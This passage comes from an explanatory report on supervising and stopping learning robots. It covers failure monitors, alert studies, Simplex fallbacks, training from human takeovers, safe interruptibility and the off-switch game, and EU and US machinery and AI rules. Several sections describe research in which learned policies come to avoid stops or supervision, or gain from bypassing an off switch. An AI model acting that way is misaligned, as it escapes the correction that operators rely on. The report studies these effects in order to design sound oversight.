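Researchers usually report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures a monitor catches and the share of successful runs it does not flag. A monitor that flags every run, or none, scores 50%. The table shows results on real robots. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the best of these results and also tests *SAFE* on the same tasks.

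| Monitor | Task | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel (2024) | Pushing a chair | 95% |
| FAIL-Detect (2025) | Folding a towel, wiping up a spill | About 74% |
| *SAFE* (2025) | New tasks from a set called Cube | 80% |
| *SAFE* (2025) | New kitchen tasks | 88% |
| Hide-and-Seek (2026) | New tasks from the Cube set | 91% |
| Hide-and-Seek (2026) | New kitchen tasks | 97% |

Sentinel's figure comes from only 20 runs, in which it caught all ten failures and wrongly flagged one of the ten successes. FAIL-Detect's figure is optimistic for a different reason. It averages the results of whichever scoring method did best in each test, and nobody would know beforehand which method to choose.

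Hide-and-Seek improves on *SAFE* by changing what the monitor learns from a failed run. A robot may pick up a carrot correctly and fail only when placing it in a bowl, yet *SAFE* treats the whole run as a failure. Park and colleagues instead train the monitor to score the worst moment of a failed run higher than the most suspicious moment of a successful one. The monitor has to find that moment itself. On the new kitchen tasks, 97% balanced accuracy means it missed at most 6% of failures and wrongly flagged at most 6% of successes. The robots in these tests failed more than a third of the time. If only 1% of runs failed, a monitor that caught 97% of failures and wrongly flagged 3% of successes would still give about three false alarms for every correct one.

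In the same study, novelty detectors did much worse on new tasks. In simulation, one fell from 67% on tasks it had seen to 51% on new ones, hardly better than chance, even though the researchers had also given it examples of failed runs.

None of these figures shows how many seconds of warning an operator would get. Sentinel was designed to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them, and it took 9.6 seconds on average to catch the chair-pushing failures. Hide-and-Seek's alarms came close to when the failure began. In real-robot examples from *SAFE*, the alarm sounded after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped from its grip. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026), one of the most recent methods, reached 79% accuracy on nine simulated tasks and raised its alarms, on average, 47% of the way through the maximum time allowed. Average times can also mislead, because a detector that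 immediately flags every run looks very fast. For this reason, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) leaves out of its speed ranking any method that catches fewer than 40% of failures or clears fewer than 40% of successes.

Models that watch video have been slower. The one in Sentinel took 14 seconds on average to reply, which its developers accepted because a robot making no progress rarely needs help urgently. A smaller model that Park and colleagues ran on their own hardware took 2.3 seconds per judgement and reached 71% balanced accuracy. Hide-and-Seek took a thousandth of a second and reached 84%. The operator of the robot backing towards the rack had 3.4 seconds to press the button, so a warning from the smaller model would leave about one second. Newer and larger models may judge better, but a monitor for fast movements will probably have to read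 the robot's own signals.

### Could a timer do as well?

A successful run usually ends when the robot finishes, while a failed run continues until time runs out, so a simple timer can look like an excellent failure detector. In one pair of real chair-pushing runs, the successful run ended after 16 steps and the failed one after 48. A timer set to go off at step 24 would have classified both correctly without any information about what the robot was doing.

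*EgoOddball* compared such a timer with FIPER, a published monitor that combines novelty with the spread of the policy's possible actions. The timer's balanced accuracy matched or exceeded FIPER's on four of five tasks. On the T-shaped block task, the timer scored 97% and FIPER 71%, because FIPER caught 98% of the failures but also wrongly flagged 56% of the successes. Among runs still going a quarter of the way through, FIPER did no better than chance on that task, but it did better than chance on two others.

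The researchers confirmed the cause with 816 new simulated runs. By changing only the rule for when a run ended, they raised the timer's score from 50% to 96.5%. FIPER did better against the timer on a measure that gives less credit for late alarms, where the timer never significantly beat it.

A timer is an adequate monitor for a robot that is only slow. A monitor's high score may therefore come from alarms that arrive when the operator could already see from the clock that the job was taking too long. *EgoOddball* recommends comparing monitors only on runs still in progress at the same moment, and concludes that nobody has yet shown that these warnings come early enough to be useful or that acting on them helps. It did not examine Hide-and-Seek, whose results also count an alarm at any point in a run, so run length might explain part of Hide-and-Seek's accuracy too.

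### Twenty people and a robot dog

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, a CSIRO study by Jiang, Paris and colleagues published in November 2026, measured how alerts affect the people who receive them. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor area. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with threshold alerts and one with alerts from a learned policy. They could help the robot by giving it a point to walk to. Throughout, they also had to check pictures of objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch it all the time.

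The threshold alert sounded when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | None | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored per alert | None | 50 m² | 73 m² |
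| Time to recover after an alert | None | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored 19% more ground than with no alerts and 14% more than with threshold alerts. Participants also reported a lower workload than in either other session. All four differences were statistically significant. The study does not report whether threshold alerts were significantly better than no alerts, so the gain from 569 to 596 square metres may be due to chance. The differences in trust and recovery time were not significant, and participants rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful.

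So people did better with the learned alerts without noticing that the alerts were better. Jiang and colleagues suggest that threshold alerts earned slightly more trust because they follow obvious signs that people already associate with trouble, such as a robot standing still. The alerts also came less often, about every 56 seconds instead of every 35. Fewer requests would matter even more to remote staff, who can be overloaded when the many vehicles they help all ask at once.

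Participants said the alerts meant they did not have to keep watching the robot. The alerts were designed to allow this, but it makes a failure that triggers no alert more dangerous. The study measured the area explored, not accidents, and did not count problems that both the alerts and the participants missed.

### When is it worth asking?

A threshold alert depends only on the robot's condition, while the learned policy's decision also depends on whether a person is likely to help. The policy was trained on 134 simulated missions, using data from the earlier tunnel study, in which novices had often intervened without clearly helping.

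While learning, the policy practised two predictions. One was how much progress the robot would make if left alone, and the other was how much it would make after human help. These predictions shaped the policy's picture of the situation, and a separate estimate of future reward decided whether to send an alert. The rewards worked as follows:

| What happened | Points |
|---|---|
| The robot explored new ground during a step | +1 |
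| It explored nothing new | −1 |
| An alert brought help, and the robot then made progress | +6 to +11, more for greater progress |
| An alert brought help, but no progress followed | −1 |
| Nobody responded, and the robot recovered by itself | −1 |
| Nobody responded, and the robot stayed stuck | +1 |

The resulting policy sent most of its alerts when it predicted that the robot would make little progress alone. Among those cases, it sent more when it predicted that human help would work. It would tend not to send an alert during a brief pause at a junction, but would send one if the robot was stuck in front of a gap that a person could steer it around.

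One weakness is that the policy earned the large reward whenever progress followed the help, even if the robot would have freed itself without it. To check for this, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help, so the interventions had some benefit.

The learned policy also did better than a simpler rule that used the same two predictions and sent an alert whenever expected progress was low and the expected value of help was not low. With simulated novices answering the alerts, the robot explored 217 square metres under the learned policy, 205 under the simpler rule and 190 under the threshold. However, the simulated novices always answered immediately, unlike real people.

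A robot that loses only time when it is stuck can decide whether to ask for help by weighing how useful the help would be, but this would be a bad rule in dangerous situations. If the warehouse robot had learned that its operator usually responds too late to prevent a collision, it would have less reason to send an alert even when a colleague was standing behind it. A robot in that position should not wait for an answer.

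### Monitors that act

Some monitors take control. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a much simpler one stands by. The simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify that it will keep the machine safe if it takes over within a known range of conditions. A small decision program repeatedly checks whether the machine is still within that range and switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves it.

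On the warehouse robot, the learned policy would be the complex controller, and the simple controller might only brake. With the figures used earlier, the robot travels about 0.9 metres before stopping after an automatic stop signal. If the decision program checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, the robot can move another 0.15 metres between checks. The program should therefore switch to braking when the rack is about a metre away, plus a margin for a heavy load or a wet floor.

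Like an operator who checks limits, the program does not have to determine why the robot is backing away, so it avoids the novelty detector's mistake. A protective stop works on the same principle, but a Simplex backup can do more than stop the robot. For example, it might make a drone hover and then land.

| | An alarm that asks | A monitor that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The operator | The decision program |
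| Time needed | Seconds or more | A fraction of a second |
| Result of a false alarm | An interruption | A needless halt or a change of course |
| Best suited to | Trouble with the task | Limits that engineers can state in advance |

A Simplex system also has the same weaknesses as those limits. It would not catch an action that is safe but wrong, such as throwing away a reusable thermos, and it fails if the software misreads the situation, as in the Cruise collision.

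The design also requires a simple controller that is safe from the machine's current position, which is hard to provide for a humanoid. CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes PRISM, a monitor its researchers developed with Siemens. The robot's fallback is to stand still with its arms at its sides, but that may be risky if the floor is slippery, people are close by or the robot is holding something. The researchers used simulations to find the conditions in which the fallback works, and PRISM warns the operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely. The operator can then move the robot somewhere safer, or stop it before it gets into difficulty. The announcement gives no figures for missed or false warnings, and the monitor's reliability depends on how accurately the simulations model floors and people.

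Engineers also have to decide when the complex controller gets control back. If the warehouse robot's policy resumed as soon as the robot stopped, it might back towards the rack again, and the robot could repeat this cycle for hours. After one such stop, the robot should stay where it is and ask for help.

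## Whether a learning robot accepts being stopped

Stopping a learning robot may change how it behaves later. Developers may train the robot on records of people stepping in, or reward it for finishing tasks that a stop leaves unfinished. If operators halt a warehouse robot every time it sets a box down short of a spill, it may learn to drive through spills.

### Takeovers as training data

A robot that only imitates recordings of skilled people has trouble recovering from its own mistakes, because skilled people seldom make them. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a person watched the robot, took over when it got into danger, steered it back to safety and returned control. The researchers added only the person's actions during takeovers to the training data, retrained the robot and repeated the process. A car that had to weave between parked vehicles learned faster and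 more steadily this way than by imitating recordings alone.

The researchers also used the takeovers to set a threshold for the robot's uncertainty, which they measured by how much several versions of its controller disagreed. They set the threshold to the average uncertainty at the most recent quarter of takeovers. An operator who often takes over needlessly, when uncertainty is low, would therefore lower the threshold, and the robot would seem unsafe in places it handles well.

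HG-DAgger treats whatever the person does as correct, but recent measurements suggest it often isn't. *Q-OIL* estimates that people's actions during takeovers led to routes about 3.2 times as long as the best available, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of the takeovers moved the robot further from its goal.

Robots can learn these flaws. In *ROVE* (2026), researchers at XPENG Robotics and several universities trained a humanoid to wipe a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster. Operators controlled it with their own bodies and often hesitated after taking over because they needed time to match its pose. Training with HG-DAgger made the robot hesitant too, and it did worse at both tasks than before. The researchers' own method gave more weight to actions that seemed to bring the task closer to completion. With this method, success rose over three rounds from 45%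 to 80% at the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at the toaster.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline when a robot had to hang a decorative knot on a hook. With HG-DAgger, success fell to 40% as poor takeovers accumulated. The researchers' alternative, which imitates operators closely only where their actions are consistent, reached 100%. They also found that stepping in at every minor mistake slowed training and made the robot rely on help, so they wrote a procedure telling operators when to intervene.

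### What a needless halt teaches

Those studies mostly concern clumsy corrections. After a needless halt, an operator may skilfully correct a robot that had made no mistake. For example, when the warehouse robot sets down its box, an operator might take over and have it carry the box across the wet floor to the bay. HG-DAgger would then train the robot to carry boxes across wet floors.

Stepping in earlier doesn't avoid this. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a system that shows the operator a preview of the robot's movement so they can take over before it happens. Training then pairs the rejected plan with what the operator did instead. If the operator rejects a plan needlessly, nobody finds out that it would have worked.

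Other methods learn from the decision to intervene. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. They reason that people can often recognise a mistake even when they can't correct it well. For example, a driver who brakes hard just before a crash shows the car that something went wrong earlier, but not how to drive.

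This works only if people intervene more often when the robot does something bad. Suppose operators halt the warehouse robot half the time when it sets a box down before a spill, but only 5% of the time when it drives through, because driving looks normal. Setting the box down earns −0.5 on average and driving through earns −0.05, so the robot learns to drive through. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, an operator who halted every unfamiliar one would penalise about six right actions for each wrong one. The robot would learn to do what its operator expects, whether or not that is correct.

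*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) measured the effect of needless stops in a simulated moon landing. A program acted as the supervisor, and its only possible intervention was an emergency stop. The learning method penalised stops and kept the lander close to its original behaviour. After training without needless stops, the lander landed successfully 99% of the time. The success rate was 92% when an otherwise good training run had an 80% chance of containing a needless stop, and 61% when that chance was 99%.

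Missed stops did less damage than needless ones. Even when the supervisor had a 99% chance of missing each step that called for a stop, the lander succeeded in 95% of its later runs. The two rates are not directly comparable, because one is per run and the other per step. But the researchers give a plausible reason for the difference, which is that a missed stop only weakens what the robot learns, while a needless stop ends the run and hides what would have followed. Their needless stops were random, whereas an operator is likely to stop the same unfamiliar actions repeatedly, which would mislead the robot more.

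Q-OIL takes nearly the opposite approach to RLIF. It gives a small bonus to the actions people take during an intervention, which encourages the robot to try them, and the robot learns whether they were good from the reward for finishing the task. In tests with four real people supervising simulated robots, Q-OIL beat all the other methods, while RLIF failed to learn in the time allowed. However, if the bonus spreads to the steps before the takeover, the robot learns to value the situations in which it was failing. In a small grid world, a robot trained this way got stuck instead of reaching its goal.

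### Learning to avoid the stop

A robot can also learn to avoid being stopped even when nobody intended the stop to teach it anything. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on an outdoor trip, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it receives no reward. An outdoor trip therefore yields an average reward of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner still considers the outdoor job more important.

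Orseau and Armstrong call a robot safely interruptible if interruptions do not affect what it eventually learns to do. It should learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so that it neither avoids nor seeks interruptions. Their approach treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's choices, not as part of the task.

Whether a robot has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value Q of taking an action a in a situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward r plus the value of what comes next, discounted by a factor γ:

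Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Q-learning values going outside by the best next action, which is still to carry the box even when the person shuts the robot down there. Ignoring the discount, that value stays at 1, above the 0.6 for sorting. Sarsa includes the forced shutdowns in its estimate, which comes to 0.5. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, but Sarsa can be fixed with a small change. After an interruption, its update should use an action the robot would have chosen itself. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning method can be fixed this easily, including methods that adjust a policy directly without estimating the values of actions.

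Their proof also needs conditions that a real warehouse does not meet. The robot has to try every action in every situation infinitely often, so at first it cannot be interrupted every time. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct. RLIF puts a penalty for interventions into the reward, and Q-learning would learn to avoid that penalty like any other. *UniIntervene* (2026) also subtracts a penalty for each human intervention from the task reward. A robot can increase this kind of reward by working better or by finding ways not to be stopped.

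Removing the penalty may not keep a robot from learning to avoid stops. In one test, Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so training should have left the lander's behaviour unchanged. But the learning program treated each stop as the end of the run, with nothing to come afterwards, so the lander still learned to avoid stops and its success rate fell sharply. Developers can avoid this error by recording a stop as a break in the data, so that the program still estimates what would have followed.

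### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility keeps a robot from learning about interruptions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead analyzes when a robot that could disable its off switch does better by leaving it enabled. In the paper's model, the robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only an estimate. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

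| The robot's choice | The person presses the switch | The person does not |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Bypass the switch and act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so by waiting the robot gets the good outcomes without the bad ones. Its gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's estimates and π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. With a rational person, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

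Suppose a right action is worth 10 to the warehouse operator and a wrong one −20. The next table assumes, as before, that an unfamiliar action has a 14% chance of being wrong for the less capable robot and a 4% chance for the more capable one. The operator stops every wrong action but may also stop some right ones.

| | Less capable robot | More capable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without waiting | 5.8 | 8.8 |
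| Waits, and the operator makes no mistakes | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| Waits, and the operator halts 20% of right actions | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Waits, and the operator halts 50% of right actions | 4.3 | 4.8 |

Both robots gain by waiting for the operator's decision if the operator is perfect. If the operator halts a fifth of the right actions, the less capable robot still gains by waiting, but the more capable one does better by bypassing the switch. Waiting stops benefiting the more capable robot when the operator halts about 8% of right actions, and the less capable robot at about 33%. In this model, needless halts weaken a robot's reason to accept being stopped, most of all when the robot is usually right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence in an extreme case, saying that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

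The original analysis of human error assumed that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that people's mistakes follow a particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's best choice in the basic model for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes. That choice depends on only five statistics, though someone would still have to estimate them for a real operator.

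A more serious objection for robots is that the person in the game knows what the action is worth, while an operator at the far end of the aisle may not know about the spill. The operator could reason perfectly and still halt a robot that should act, so a robot that had detected the spill would expect a worse result from waiting for their decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the person and the robot have different information. Showing the operator a clear camera image before they decide would reduce the problem.

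The robot also has less reason to wait as it becomes more certain about what people want. Designers could keep it permanently unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They concede that a robot with other ways to learn might disable the switch first, gather information and then decide for itself.

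Carey (2018) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programming error in the robot's reward or initial beliefs could remove its reason to obey. He argued that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part works correctly.

### Keeping the stop out of the robot's reach

A physical stop circuit can be that small part. In the off-switch game the robot can disable the switch, but designers can deny a real robot that choice. The redundant stop circuits described earlier work whatever the learned policy computes. For a robot that learns, designers should also prevent the policy from changing the safety controller's settings, resetting a stop or sending messages on the safety network. The policy should not receive the state of the button or the signal from a portable stop control as input, so that it cannot learn to respond to them. The arm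 should not be able to reach a stop button or stack boxes in front of one.

With this separation, an operator can still stop the robot even after training it badly through needless halts. But the robot can detect a person walking towards the button with its cameras, and can learn where and when stops tend to happen.

In Pronovost and colleagues' experiment, a supervisor stopped a simulated lander when it descended too fast near the ground. When the researchers trained the lander with RLIF, it avoided stops without touching the switch by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. The warehouse robot might similarly learn to avoid the aisle where its operator stands, or to move so quickly that it finishes before anyone can react. A slow operator makes it even harder for a robot to learn what caused the stop. When stops came 32 simulation steps late, the lander trained with RLIF succeeded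 only 1% of the time, compared with 62% when they came immediately.

Keeping the lander close to its original behaviour largely solved this problem, because that behaviour already included some knowledge of how to land. But the lander still sometimes crashed into the ground when the supervisor stopped it only for problems with its sideways movement and ignored other problems.

Fewer stops can therefore mean that the robot is improving or that it is avoiding supervision. Developers can tell the difference by also measuring how many tasks it completes, which jobs and routes it now avoids, and how it performs in simulation when nobody can stop it.

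They can also keep the policy fixed during work and retrain it later from reviewed records. The reviewer should label each stop as necessary, needless or unclear. Deleting the needless ones is risky, because Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted runs can also bias the robot. A stop would still take effect immediately on the warehouse floor, but it would not change the policy until someone had checked whether there was a spill.

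## Who may stop the robot, and what the law requires

A stop circuit that the robot cannot influence still needs someone to press the button. That person must have permission to press it, be able to reach it, and trust that they won't lose their job for doing so. A temporary worker who sees the warehouse robot backing towards a colleague may know where the button is but still look for a supervisor first. If that takes three seconds, the robot travels another 4.5 metres.

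### Permission to stop

Stop-work authority is the right of anyone on a site to halt work they believe is dangerous. The US regulator of offshore drilling made it compulsory in 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 people. Under the rule, everyone on an offshore site may stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. One designated person decides when work may resume, and the company must record that decision in writing.

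Giving workers the right to stop work may not be enough. The rig's owner, Transocean, already told its employees to interrupt unsafe work. But in a survey of the crew a few weeks before the explosion, about 46% felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the national commission that investigated the disaster. The question was about reporting, and stopping a rig probably takes more courage. The difference between the Toyota and Ford plants also suggests that the right alone may not be enough, since workers at both had a cord but pulled it 2,000 times a week at Toyota and twice a week at Ford.

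Production pressure also leads people to disable safety devices. Based on safety specialists' judgments, a 2006 report by Germany's industrial accident insurers estimated that people had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or from time to time. The figure concerns guards and sensors more than emergency stops, but operators have a similar reason to tape over a warehouse robot's sensor if it halts the robot every time a trolley passes. Managers can check for this by inspecting the sensors, because a drop in the number of stops would look like an improvement.

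Missing permissions or instructions can keep someone from stopping a robot, just as an out-of-reach button can. A remote operator's login may show the robot's video but not let them halt it. A night cleaner may work in the same aisle as the robot without having been told which button stops it.

Labour law protects people who stop work, but mostly when the danger is serious and immediate.

| Place | When the law protects a worker | What the employer may not do |
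|---|---|---|
| European Union (1989 directive) | They leave a serious, imminent and unavoidable danger, or act against a serious and imminent one when they cannot reach a superior | Put them at a disadvantage, unless they acted carelessly |
| United States (OSHA rule) | They refuse a task in good faith because of a real danger of death or serious injury, with no time for an inspection and, where possible, after asking the employer to fix it | Punish the refusal |
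| China (Work Safety Law) | They stop work in an emergency that directly endangers people | Cut their pay or benefits, or dismiss them |

A box on the floor is none of these things. The three laws would do little to help an operator who halts the robot on a 14% suspicion, finds a real spill and delays a lorry. The employer's own rules have to cover that case, ideally by stating that nobody will be disciplined for halting the robot in good faith, even if the halt was unnecessary.

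### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

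One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pumps started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and switched them off. More than a third of the uranium core melted. News reports blamed human error, and a journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone.

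The operators' override made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that misleadingly stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish argues that blaming operator error leaves out the people who made these decisions.

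She also discusses the Tempe crash. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. The crash is a mixed example because an attentive driver would have had time to react, but the operator had not chosen to remove the second operator, delay the braking or leave the camera footage unwatched. The remote agent in Austin would be a clearer case if the agent alone were blamed for the car passing the school bus, since the car's prompt had combined two questions.

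The main reply to Elish is that people pay more attention when they know they are responsible. Some experimental evidence supports this. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that students doing a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. So telling operators that nothing is their fault could make them less careful.

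But the experiment does not show that blame after an accident has the same effect. Its participants knew beforehand what they would be held accountable for, and they could control it. An employer can create the same conditions by holding the operator accountable for watching the screen and pressing the button, and a named manager accountable for the alarms, displays and shift lengths. Operators have a reason to stop the robot at every surprise if the company punishes only failures to stop it, and a reason to let it keep running if the company counts only lost minutes.

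### Machinery rules from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine in the EU. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, and recent delays to the EU's AI rules did not change that date, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). It largely excludes cars, aircraft and research machines for temporary use in laboratories, so it would cover the warehouse robot but not a driverless taxi.

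Its emergency stop rules resemble those of ISO 13850. The stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and where necessary it must trigger protective movements. That wording could allow a humanoid to kneel before it cuts its power. A manufacturer may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, and a maker of balancing robots might try to argue that it would not.

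However, these stopping rules do not apply to a mobile machine's travel, so they would cover the warehouse robot's arm but not its wheels. Separate rules require mobile machines to brake and stop safely on any ground and with any load their makers allow. Autonomous mobile machines must also either work inside a protected enclosure or detect nearby people and obstacles, and some will need to do both.

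The regulation also introduces a supervisor, a person who watches autonomous mobile machinery remotely and need not watch it all the time. Where a machine needs this supervision, four main conditions apply:

- The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires them to step in.
- They may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
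- They may do so only while they can see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera, and while its protective devices are working.
- The machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is off.

The second condition appears to exclude some milder overrides. A supervisor who reroutes the warehouse robot through the next aisle is doing more than moving it to safety, so they would probably need a control system that meets the separate rules for remote driving.

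The third condition makes sense for starting a robot but is odd for stopping one. Read literally, it would disable the remote stop when the video freezes, which is when a supervisor may most want to use it. The regulation partly makes up for this by requiring the machine to carry out its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders. A manufacturer could also make the robot stop automatically when the video is lost.

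Other clauses address problems that earlier experiments revealed. Designers must avoid monitoring that requires "lengthy concentration". Where relevant, a machine whose behaviour develops through learning must communicate what it is going to do and why, in a form operators can understand. It must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and neither learning nor an operator's changes may alter its safety limits in a way that could be dangerous. None of these clauses sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum of half an hour's continuous monitoring, so manufacturers and inspectors will have to decide what meets the requirements.

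### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act has a more general rule on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The current wording, on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, lists what the people in charge of a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Requirement | What it could mean for the warehouse operator |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect unexpected performance | Knowing that glare can look like a spill to the robot |
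| Stay aware of automation bias | Remembering that a silent alarm does not prove the robot is right |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that "wet floor: 60% likely" is an estimate |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Having the box carried across a floor that is dry |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Pressing a button that doesn't make the arm drop its load |

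The requirement on automation bias is the least demanding. A manufacturer could meet its wording by adding a page to the manual, but this might do little to reduce the bias, since training and instructions did not reliably prevent it in the studies described earlier.

Article 14 does not yet apply. According to the law firm Cooley, it was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as those that sort job applications, and a year later to AI in regulated products. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, mainly because the technical standards were late.

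Under the same amendment, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the amendment, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. From January 2027 until those additions take effect, a robot maker in the EU must follow the Machinery Regulation as it stands.

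The move may drop the duty in Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26 is not on the amendment's list of articles that the Commission must carry over. The future rules may therefore require a robot to have a good stop control without requiring the warehouse to give anyone the authority to use it. Member states can fill this gap, because the Machinery Regulation lets them set their own rules to protect workers who use machines.

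It is also unclear which robots the additions will cover. They concern AI that is a high-risk product or a safety component. The amended definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people, which could cover a learned policy that drives a heavy robot. But under the amendment's introduction, AI intended only for automation or convenience does not perform a safety function, and a manufacturer may prefer to describe its policy that way.

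### The United States, China and the home

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. OSHA has mostly regulated robots through general rules, such as the duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards and the requirement to lock off power before maintenance. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, but an employer who ignores it may find that hard to defend after an accident.

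States make many of the rules for driverless vehicles. A California law passed in 2024 requires companies, from July 2026, to let emergency crews speak to a remote human operator through a device on the car. Crews can also order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area. This gives some influence to people like the rescuers at the Cruise collision, who could see things the software couldn't detect.

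China's planned compulsory standards for humanoids would bind manufacturers there more firmly than a voluntary standard does.

A robot in a home has no trained operator. The main international standard for such robots is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots such as mobile servants and machines that carry people. ISO has been revising it under a new title that refers to service robots, a broader group. The standards still cover humanoids poorly. Le Fil Robotique reported in September 2026 that a review of five planned ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots had found none of them published.

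The Machinery Regulation protects consumers as well as workers, but it exempts some household appliances. Its list of exemptions does not mention home robots, so a manufacturer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether a humanoid that loads the dishwasher is an exempt appliance.

People at home would have to decide fairly often whether to stop a robot. The humanoid maker Figure AI said in September 2026 that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials in homes where they had not trained, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). In the other 183, someone watching would have had to work out whether the robot was still processing, stuck or about to do damage. A child or visitor should be able to stop such a robot, while restarting it could require an adult who has checked the room.

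### A dispute about emergency stops

Figure AI also faces a lawsuit that concerns emergency stops. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in November 2025, alleging that the company fired him for warning executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull.

According to the law firm DDG, he says in his complaint that he recommended keeping a certified emergency stop and that the company had no formal system for tracking near misses. Kalil, in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, lists further allegations that the company dropped a certification for the emergency stop, that staff stood close to robots without reliable stop controls, and that the company removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

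Figure denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson said that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his claims in court. But according to the complaint, the company told him in September 2025 that he was leaving because of a "change in direction". As of early December 2026, none of the claims had gone to trial.

Nobody outside the case can yet say which account is right. The allegations concern safety work that is easy to postpone, because a company can film a robot folding laundry without certifying its emergency stop. A company can protect that work by requiring the safety team's written approval before anyone removes a safety feature, and by letting its head of safety report to the board as well as to the executives who set the launch date.

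### After the stop

Once the robot has stopped, someone should first check whether anyone is hurt or trapped, and whether the robot can safely stay where it is. Then they should save the record before restarting any computer, since a restart may erase it. For the warehouse robot, the record would include:

- the raw video and sensor readings from before the unfamiliar action until after the stop
- the objects the software had detected, and the path it had planned
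- the versions of the learned policy and the safety software
- every alarm and command, with its time
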